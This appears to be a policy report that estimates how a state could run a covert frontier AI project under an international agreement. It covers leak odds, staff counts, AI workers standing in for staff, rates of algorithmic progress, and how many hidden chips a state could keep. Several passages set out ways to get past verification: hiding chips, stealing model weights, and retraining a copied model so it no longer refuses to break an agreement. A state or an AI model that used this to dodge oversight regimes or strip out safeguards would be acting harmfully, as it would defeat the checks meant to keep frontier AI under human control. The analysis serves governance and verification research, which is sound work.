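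These cases suggest that insiders are very good at revealing a program's purpose and scale but often do so late. However, the cases include only insiders who became famous. Intelligence agencies rarely name their sources, and other informants may have spoken much earlier. Kemp's account of how American agencies discovered the Iranian and Libyan centrifuge programs by watching the people involved supports this possibility.

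### How likely someone is to talk

A simple calculation shows why leaders worry about the number of people who know. Suppose that each person has the same chance, p, of exposing the project in any one year, and that people act independently. The chance that at least one of n people does so within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each staff member has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in any given year, a staff of 100 has a 63 percent chance of at least one leak within ten years, and a staff of 300 has a 95 percent chance.

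The Soviet program shows how badly a guess at p, the chance that a given person leaks in a given year, can go wrong. If Biopreparat employed an average of 20,000 people for fifteen years, it accumulated 300,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. If p were one in a thousand, it would have been practically impossible for the program to go that long without a leak. A rate of one in 300,000 fits better, and at that rate a program of 5,000 people would have a 15 percent chance of a leak within ten years.

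One defection is far too little evidence to estimate how often staff defect, and many Biopreparat employees knew only part of what the program did. Still, the example shows that a closed state can keep a very large staff quiet for a long time. This would probably be harder in an open society, so an American covert project might have to stay much smaller than a Chinese one to have the same risk of exposure.

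### How many people could build frontier AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, wrote both *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. They give rough estimates of how many people inspectors might need to watch:

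| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the field, and one lab head's figure of under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| Researchers relevant to frontier AI overall | Tens of thousands | Judgment, between the narrow and broad counts |
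| People at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI platforms and students on online courses |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. The six contributor lists, for models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, add up to 2,708 names. MIRI's researchers nearly doubled that total to cover companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail for their contributors to be counted. The lists can include people with minor roles, and they omit anyone who joined later. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, gave the estimate of fewer than 150 when asked about people he would trust with a very large computing budget. A covert project would need more staff, since those people rely on many others.

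Even so, the group is small enough for governments to watch a good part of it. The draft treaty would let inspectors track where former frontier researchers work and interview them about what they do. It cites a precedent from the 1990s, when an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. If a few hundred leading researchers left their jobs and stopped appearing in public, their absence would itself be a sign of a covert project. The project could avoid this by hiring less prominent people or by employing recruits part-time while they kept their old jobs, but either choice would slow it down.

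The interviews proposed in MIRI's draft treaty might reveal less than intended, because the draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee them to guard against misconduct by inspectors. A scientist on a covert state project would then have to confess in front of the state that ran it. The treaty's offer of asylum for informants and their families is a better answer, as it lets them escape the state they inform on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests rewards, modeled on an American program that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well and note that both have strong precedents.

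### What illegality and vetting would do to hiring

If frontier research became a crime, most researchers would probably stop doing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives an informal guess that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. It argues that prison sentences and social stigma would deter researchers, and that investors would take their money elsewhere.

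That guess covers everyone who might break the rules, and it probably fits rogue companies and academics better than a state. A government running a covert project can promise its staff immunity, pay them well and tell them that the work is a patriotic duty. If 1 to 10 percent of the effort of 5,000 people continued, it would equal the work of 50 to 500 people. That might be enough for a serious project if they were the right people and worked together, but they would achieve much less if they were scattered across dozens of small groups.

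Vetting would cut the pool further. AI Frontiers reports that a standard American government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. An American project that adopted South Africa's rule on citizenship would lose all of them, along with those from India, Europe and everywhere else. If it relaxed the rule, it would have to accept people whose relatives a foreign government could threaten. China would have less trouble, because so many of the researchers are Chinese citizens by birth, but other governments would notice if all those working abroad went home.

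Living conditions also affect recruiting. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. But under an agreement, no startup could legally offer them frontier research. A covert project might be the only employer offering it, which would make recruiting easier than it is for a secret project today.

### AI systems as staff

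All of this assumes that people do the research, but AI systems are quickly taking on more of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed without human help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 35 percent, up from 13 percent.

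OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code to serve models to users. A covert project has no customers, so this weakness would hurt it less than it hurts OpenAI.

A covert project can avoid much of the trouble that human staff cause by using AI workers. It can copy them instead of recruiting people, so nobody notices staff leaving other jobs. Leaders can let every copy know everything about the project, because copies that never leave the building don't increase the number of people who might talk. Leaders can also read everything the copies write, which no government could do with its scientists.

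It is uncertain whether AI workers could ever inform on their owners. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. It would work best where the developer still controlled the model, because a state that had copied the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing.

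Automated research has no equivalent in weapons history. The closest parallel is the gas centrifuge, which let a few dozen people do enrichment work that had once employed thousands. But centrifuges could not replace the engineers who designed them, and a bomb program could not copy its physicists to get more of them.

### What AI workers cost in chips

AI workers occupy chips that a covert project needs for experiments, as copies of a stolen model would. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many copies of an automated researcher can run in parallel, but only as long as there is compute for them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

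If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $2,400 pays for about 33 of them for a day, and $23,000 pays for about 320. These GPU counts are probably too high, since list prices include a profit margin. At these counts, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could supply about 300 people at the median rate or about 30 at the highest, if it ran nothing else.

Automation could therefore widen a legal developer's lead over a covert competitor. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration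 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. The effect of agents is also hard to separate from that of extra chips. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but their available compute had also grown substantially.

### Losing the informants or watching the chips

The pessimistic view is that automating AI research removes the best way to detect violations of an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find covert projects, and both depend largely on people. It warns that once AI systems can do the research, a cheater needs only compute. Copies of a small model might run on consumer hardware, where nobody would find them.

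On the optimistic view, if compute is all a cheater needs, inspectors can concentrate on chips, which they can count, and data centers, which they can sometimes see from space. Watching AI systems closely also raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching thousands of researchers. The number of chips a state can hide limits how many AI workers it can run in secret.

The pessimistic view probably overstates how many informants would disappear. In the early 1980s, 60 of the 100 people in South Africa's weapons program did administrative and security work, which automated research would not replace. Suppose a covert AI project needed 150 researchers and the same proportion of support staff, for a total of 375 people. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 98 percent. If AI replaced nine-tenths of the researchers,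 that chance would fall only to 91 percent. It would drop sharply only if the support staff didn't know what the building was for. The draft treaty's protections for informants already cover contractors, suppliers and public officials.

The optimistic view depends on how much compute the research takes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100e for about half of the innovations behind two prominent models. No known method could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important ideas show their full benefit only at that scale. AI workers could produce many promising ideas on hidden chips, but the project would still need a much larger cluster to find out which of them worked.

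Automation therefore helps some cheaters much more than others. It greatly helps a state that has enough hidden chips but can't find enough researchers it trusts. Until now, a country without its own AI specialists could hardly have run a covert frontier project. A state with skilled researchers but few hidden chips gains little from automation, because it is short of compute.

The timing of an agreement matters for the same reason. Chan and colleagues report that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, a year before the deal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If he is right, inspectors under such a deal could no longer rely on a cheater needing hundreds of scarce researchers, though they could still look for the chips and the people who keep them running.

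## Public research and a moving frontier

A state building its first atomic bomb has a fixed target. The physics has not changed since the 1940s, and the gun-type device South Africa finished in 1979 worked on the same principle as the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima. By then the superpowers had thousands of far more powerful hydrogen bombs, but South Africa's device could still have destroyed a city center. A rival can make a small arsenal less useful by building missile defenses, but designing better bombs of its own would do little to reduce the threat.

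Much of the value of an AI system depends on how it compares with other systems, and the frontier moves within months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A covert project that finished a year behind the frontier would therefore have a weaker model than one anybody could download. Being behind matters less for some uses. A model that can help a terrorist make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear, although defenders may by then be using them.

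Public research helps a covert project because published methods are free to read and reduce the compute needed to reach a given goal. But developers who work in the open use the same methods, and they also have customers, income and a steady supply of new chips, so the frontier may advance faster than the project can.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. At a rate of 3× a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year and 1.1 × 10^26 the year after. They also use the term "effective compute" for the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A covert project gains effective compute as methods improve, even if it never adds a chip.

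Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2× to 6×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging the trends at many capability levels, using subjective weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22× (1.54× to 6.75×), but that figure measures how fast the price of running open-weight models is falling, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, not the cost of training them.

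One calculation shows where much of the uncertainty comes from. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods behind it. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Converting that into a reduction in compute requires k, which was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average k was 0.168, which gives a reduction of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. But the newest generation alone gave 20× and the middle one 4×, with only four models in each. The full range of estimates runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

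Even a correct average could mislead about a covert project. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A paper can describe how a company made its data without including any of it. Some of the savings also come from distillation, which helps a follower catch up cheaply but doesn't help anyone surpass the original model.

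### Revenue and new chips

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $2.1 billion a year. By August 2026 the figure was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so the total is slightly imprecise, but that difference can't account for a fifty-fold rise. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. Customers also show developers where their models fail in real work.

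Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing about 4× a year, and OpenAI's about 3×. A rich government could use taxes to replace the revenue its covert project would lose, so money alone need not hold the project back. Buying chips at that pace without anyone noticing would be much harder.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100e. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would be hard but perhaps possible to hide, is a seventeenth of that. Suppose OpenAI's compute triples every year, in line with its spending, while the covert cluster stays the same size, and algorithmic progress gives both a further 3× a year. OpenAI's effective compute then grows 9× a year and the covert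 project's only 3×, so the covert project needs two years to make the gain that OpenAI makes in one. It starts about fifteen months behind and falls another six months behind every year.

If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, the project starts ten months behind and falls only about four months further behind each year. Faster public research shortens the lag because more of the frontier's progress then comes from methods the project can also use. These figures assume that OpenAI's methods become public immediately, which favors the project, and that new methods help a small cluster as much as a large one, which may be wrong.

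### What eight chips can discover

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible even with a limit of 8 H100s.

One of these innovations is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips and a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at half speed could repeat in about eleven hours. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of getting an identical result, but some of these needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

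DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of what published methods can do for a developer with limited hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours of training with 30.8 million for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better, even though Meta used superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. By Barnett's count, twelve of the 17 innovations behind the model came from outside DeepSeek.

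Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A covert project could probably hide that many. The evidence covers only published successes, which is its larger weakness. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, work inside closed companies, and many of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked in a large model.

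### What larger computers add

Barnett asked how much compute it took to invent a method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much compute each method saves, and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold saving. When they added other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested themselves, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

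Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest only when they looked at larger models. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to a large training run of 2023, the difference was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the two changes make up 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For somebody training very small models throughout, total progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

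An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns an extreme version of this into a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a developer's training compute limits how much capability it can gain from better algorithms. Once it reaches that limit, further algorithmic improvements do nothing until it gets more chips. A covert project with a fixed cluster could then reach a point where no published paper would help it.

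The same appendix offers an explanation that is more favorable to the cheater. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that suit small computers. Barnett expects something similar. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because frontier developers have never had to stop scaling up.

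The 88 percent figure is also open to doubt. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, but the work extrapolates the results to 10^23 FLOP, 100,000 times as much. The work also leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress, and AI improved in the year before Epoch's article even though training compute grew little.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is also large by the standards of this research. At half speed, it would take about twenty minutes to do the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP training run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold saving. It could make full use of the Transformer and the other methods developers had by 2023, but it would miss any gains that appear only in training runs larger than its own.

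A project with few chips would probably suffer more from being unable to test ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with the small models of 2019. A researcher with eight chips could therefore discard a valuable idea and spend a year on one that fails at large scale.

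As long as open developers keep running large experiments and publishing the results, a covert project can learn from them which ideas work on large models. A paper that reports success on a large model is more useful to the project than the idea alone, because it saves the project a test it would barely have the resources to run.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Research in cryptographic theory requires no uranium and few computers, so its history helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of a shortage of materials. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical methods in 1973 and 1974. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a team at MIT followed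 in 1977 with essentially the same method that Cocks had found.

GCHQ was years ahead but made little use of the discovery, which was hard to implement on the computers of the time. It did not tell the public until 1997, when the academics' versions were already protecting payments on the internet. Secrecy had cut GCHQ off from the outsiders who tried to break the methods, improved them and built products around them, though it had not slowed the discovery. But GCHQ was not racing anyone, and a covert project trying to build superintelligence would be less likely to leave a breakthrough unused.

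### How a halt changes the inflow of ideas

An agreement can stop the frontier from moving, cut off the supply of new ideas, or do both. The combination makes a large difference to a covert project:

| Rules | New ideas that reach the project | Distance from the open frontier |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | Published methods, some of them tested on very large models | Grows every year |
| Large training runs halted, research still published | Published methods, tested only on small models | Shrinks, perhaps quickly |
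| Both halted | Leaks and the project's own work | Shrinks slowly |

Even without a halt, a state might hide a project because rivals would try to stop it or deny it chips. Its researchers would read everything their competitors published and still fall further behind, by four to six months a year in the calculation above. The leading American companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so the lag would be longer unless the project had spies.

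A halt on large training runs takes away the open developers' main advantage. They can still earn money from their existing models, but they can't spend it on training bigger ones. If research continues in public, each useful paper helps the covert project get closer to the frontier, which the halt holds in place. The project could catch up at once by copying the weights of an existing model, but it would need new methods to go further.

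Suppose the project has 10,000 H100e and the best open model took 10^27 FLOP. The project can start a training run immediately or wait for better methods and finish the run faster. If it waits t years, its total time is

T = t + W / r^t

where W is the number of years the run would take with today's methods and r is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The table gives the shortest possible total at several rates, first for matching the frozen frontier and then for a goal that would take ten times as much compute with today's methods.

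| Yearly fall in compute needed | Matching the frontier (10^27 FLOP) | Going well past it (10^28 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1.12× | 3.2 years | 20 years |
| 1.3× | 3.2 years | 12 years |
| 3× | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 10× | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

These totals ignore broken chips and failed runs, and they assume that the project puts everything into one model. The differences between the rows matter more than the exact numbers. At Epoch's best guess of 10× a year, published research would let a fairly small hidden cluster go well past the frontier in a little over two years. The 20-fold gain for very small models, spread over eleven years, is roughly 1.3× a year. At that rate the same goal would take twelve years, and many of the chips would fail before then.

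Which row applies depends on how well research goes when large experiments are illegal. Barnett's list suggests that it would go quite well, while the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that it would slow down a lot. The cheater might have an advantage because it could take ideas that lawful researchers had tried only on small models, test them on its 10,000 chips, and be the only one to learn which worked.

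*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what could happen if progress never slowed. Governments would have to keep lowering the legal limit on training, and clusters too small to find would become dangerous. If one consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore treats chip controls and research restrictions as parts of one agreement, and holds that neither would be enough alone. It guesses that, under criminal penalties, at most a tenth of research effort would continue. If a rate of 3× a year fell in proportion, it would drop to about 1.12×, and the project in the table would need twenty years. The project could shorten that with its own researchers or AI systems, but it would be doing nearly all the work itself. It would still have every paper published before the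 ban, since no government can recall those.

If a ban stops other people from publishing, an open program would lose their papers too, so most of that slowdown is not due to secrecy. Secrecy also keeps the project from asking outsiders to check its results or build on them. Estimates of how long a covert project would take under an agreement often combine the two effects, and an estimate made for one set of rules may be badly wrong for another.

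A ban on research is also harder to enforce than one on large data centers. Inspectors might catch some violators who publish their work, perhaps on principle. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the IAEA already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Such searches would do little to expose a covert state project, whose researchers would read published papers without publishing their own.

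### The argument over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make AI research far more open. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the principle as roughly that everyone can see whatever one AI researcher can see, including training code and designs. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, listed this as its second principle, after buying time. Governments could spot a dangerous line of research and agree to ban it. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods, because they couldn't keep them to themselves.

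A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan controls giant clusters but lets researchers discuss almost anything. The commenter argued that limits on data centers would hardly matter if someone published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and quoted the researcher Steve Byrnes, who expects that tens of thousands of actors could use such a method once it is known. The commenter wanted governments to treat advanced AI research somewhat like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing it. The proposal would also have American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories to keep watch.

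The plan treats algorithms as inherently hard to contain and accepts that any new approach would go straight to covert projects. It therefore aims to make most progress come from larger training runs. Where research on methods continues, regulators would favor advances that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software built around particular chips.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation: if the frontier advanced only by adding compute, transparency would give a hidden cluster nothing new to copy, and the cluster would fall behind as fast as the frontier advanced. But the plan needs many more chips. Some could go missing, and if the agreement collapsed, its members would have far more compute to race with.

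Another commenter preferred the opposite approach of restricting chips heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. A covert project would then have fewer chips to divert, but it could share in most of the progress that still took place.

Keeping research secret would also do little to restrain the two governments best able to cheat. In the same discussion, a participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it in secret. Restricting publication would mainly keep breakthroughs from smaller states and private groups. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there were political support, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

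*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full openness with three alternatives: publishing research with sensitive parts removed, guarding algorithms closely, and banning research that needs a lot of compute. It rates full openness best for informing public debate among the options that allow new training runs, and worst for keeping algorithms secret. It recommends full openness for now.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a breakthrough that needs little computing power is. One defender of the plan said that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues found. But their figure measures how much computing power past methods saved, and a different kind of AI might not follow the same pattern. The Transformer took little computing power to discover, but its largest gains came only with much larger computers. A covert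 project could learn of a similar breakthrough from a published paper, but it would need hidden chips to get the full benefit. If the breakthrough worked well on small computers, a project with only a few chips could use it.

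## Adding the parts: estimates of the covert AI penalty

A covert AI project takes longer because it has far fewer chips than its open competitors, but it saves time by using whatever research they publish. A single large training run is enough to show how these effects combine.

### One training run, open and hidden

Suppose that a model takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, and at about half that in the 16-bit format that developers often use for training. Chips in a large cluster also lose time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of the 16-bit speed. Each H100 then performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. (The earlier calculations used a speed 2.5 times higher, which suits a project that trains in 8-bit.)

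An open project with 1 million chips would finish in 0.8 years. A covert project with 100,000 chips would need 7.9 years, ten times as long.

The covert project can finish sooner by delaying its run. If published methods cut the compute required threefold every year, its best plan is to wait about two years and then start a run that takes 0.9 years, finishing after 2.9 years in total. This reduces the penalty from a factor of ten to less than four. The table gives the shortest total time, in years, for other numbers of chips and rates of progress.

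| Chips | No progress | 1.4× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (covert) | 79 | 13 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 (covert) | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 500,000 (covert) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 million (open) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without outside progress, a project with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. With outside progress, once a project is small enough for waiting to pay, each tenfold cut in chips adds a fixed number of years:

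ln 10 / ln r

where r is the yearly rate of progress. That comes to one year at 10×, 2.1 years at 3× and nearly seven at 1.4×. Inspectors who cut a hidden stockpile from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would therefore gain seven years if research had slowed to a crawl, but only one if it was racing ahead.

The example leaves out most of what a real project does. Developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final run. If both projects set aside half their chips for experiments, the open one takes 1.4 years and the covert one 3.5, so the multiple falls to 2.5 while the delay stays at about two years. The example also leaves out the difficulty of hiring people who can keep a secret, the mistakes they make when they can't talk to one another, and the risk of detection. Chips switched off for two years give off no heat, which makes them harder to detect, but the cheater still has to keep them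 hidden for the whole period.

The biggest omission is growth at the frontier. The covert project would finish 2.1 years after the open developer. If the open developer's effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI, it would be about a hundred times ahead by then.

### How many chips a state could hide

The example assumes 100,000 hidden chips. The most detailed estimate of the real number accompanies *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that presents Plan A. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate is that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

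People quote several other figures from the same work, not all of which measure the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share that inspectors would miss at 1.5 percent. That post is by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the scenario's writing but is not one of its listed authors. The figures can be compared using the scenario's assumed world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

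| Published figure | What it refers to | In H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | What China could hide by the start of the deal, 80 percent interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median for the hidden stock, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| About 500,000 H100e | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
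| 1.5% | Astral Codex Ten's summary of what inspectors would miss | 3 million | 1.5% |

Alexander's figure lies just above the top of the interval, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one. The branch with 500,000 H100e is at the low end, at a third of the median. The world total of 200 million H100e looks reasonable. Companies had sold more than 15 million by January 2026, and reaching 200 million three years later takes growth of about 2.4× a year, close to the 2.25× in the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*.

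A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement, while stressing that nobody knows. Owners might hide some of these chips before the agreement starts. Others could buy gaming chips and modify them, though inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. Satellites aren't much use for finding data centers smaller than about 10,000 H100e, the bottom of the range. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, which is more than the top of the range.

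MIRI's guess is well below the AI Futures Project's median in number of chips. But as a share of the 15 million H100e sold by January 2026, it is between 0.07 and 3.3 percent, which is a wider range than the AI Futures Project's with a similar center. The two groups disagree more about how many chips there would be to inspect than about how well inspectors would do. If the share that goes missing is roughly constant, a deal signed years earlier leaves a cheater with far fewer chips.

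Both estimates depend on governments' initial declarations. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A's "trustless" verification still requires each side to trust the other's initial declaration of compute, the inspectors, and the monitoring hardware. He points out that the plan aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI compute with systems, many of which do not exist yet. If coverage reached only 95 percent, the hidden stock could be 10 million H100e, and most of the calculations below would no longer apply.

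### Fourteen years for one year's work

In the branch with 500,000 H100e, the covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. According to Astral Codex Ten, a hidden project would generally need more than a decade before it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found those dates puzzling. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and without a deal superintelligence would arrive in 2030 or 2031. The commenter asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do the last year of work, particularly when nearly every method discovered along the way would be public.

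The reply was that compute drives most of the progress. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has. Plan A accepts that published methods would reach the cheater, which is one reason it favors larger clusters over better algorithms.

A gap of that size could easily produce a long delay. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research nonprofit, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same rule, a project with a two-hundredth of the compute would be about 40 times slower, so one year's work would take about 40 years. With the median stock of 1.5 million H100e, it would take about 19 years. Fourteen years is surprisingly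 short by comparison.

Published research can make up for a covert project's shortage of computing power. If the open world's last year of work is a fixed job that occupies 100 million H100e for a year, a covert project with 500,000 H100e would need 200 years to do it with no improvement in methods. The waiting formula gives about 13 years if methods improve 1.5× a year, and under six if they improve 3× a year. The scenario's date of 2044 therefore fits a world in which regulators have kept research on methods slow, as Plan A intends.

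Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that governments could slow progress in methods more than twofold. The participant imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI smoother to use and slightly smarter. By the time American regulators have picked it out from a pile of other complaints, several companies have copied it, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. If progress would otherwise be 3× a year, half the speed is about 1.7× a year, and the covert project needs ten years. If it would otherwise be 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess, half the speed is about 3.2× a year, and the wait is again under six years.

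Only part of the fourteen years is a secrecy penalty. The reply compared a hidden Chinese project with the whole world, but the penalty is the gap between a hidden project and an open one run by the same state. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. If it kept that share and used half for research, an open Chinese program in 2029 would have 10 million H100e, 20 times as many as the hidden one. At 1.5× a year, the open program would need about six years for the same job and the hidden one would need 13. Secrecy then accounts for a little over seven years, and the rest comes from China having less compute than the rest of the world combined.

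### What could shorten the wait

The estimate assumes that the covert project can't steal the best models. Under Plan A, developers would keep them in guarded data centers with connections so slow that, according to Astral Codex Ten, copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. By the mid-2030s, these models would be about as capable as the most brilliant humans. At sixteen chips per copy, 500,000 H100s could run around 31,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. A covert project that stole one would skip most of the fourteen years, so the estimate depends as much on physical security as on the number of hidden chips.

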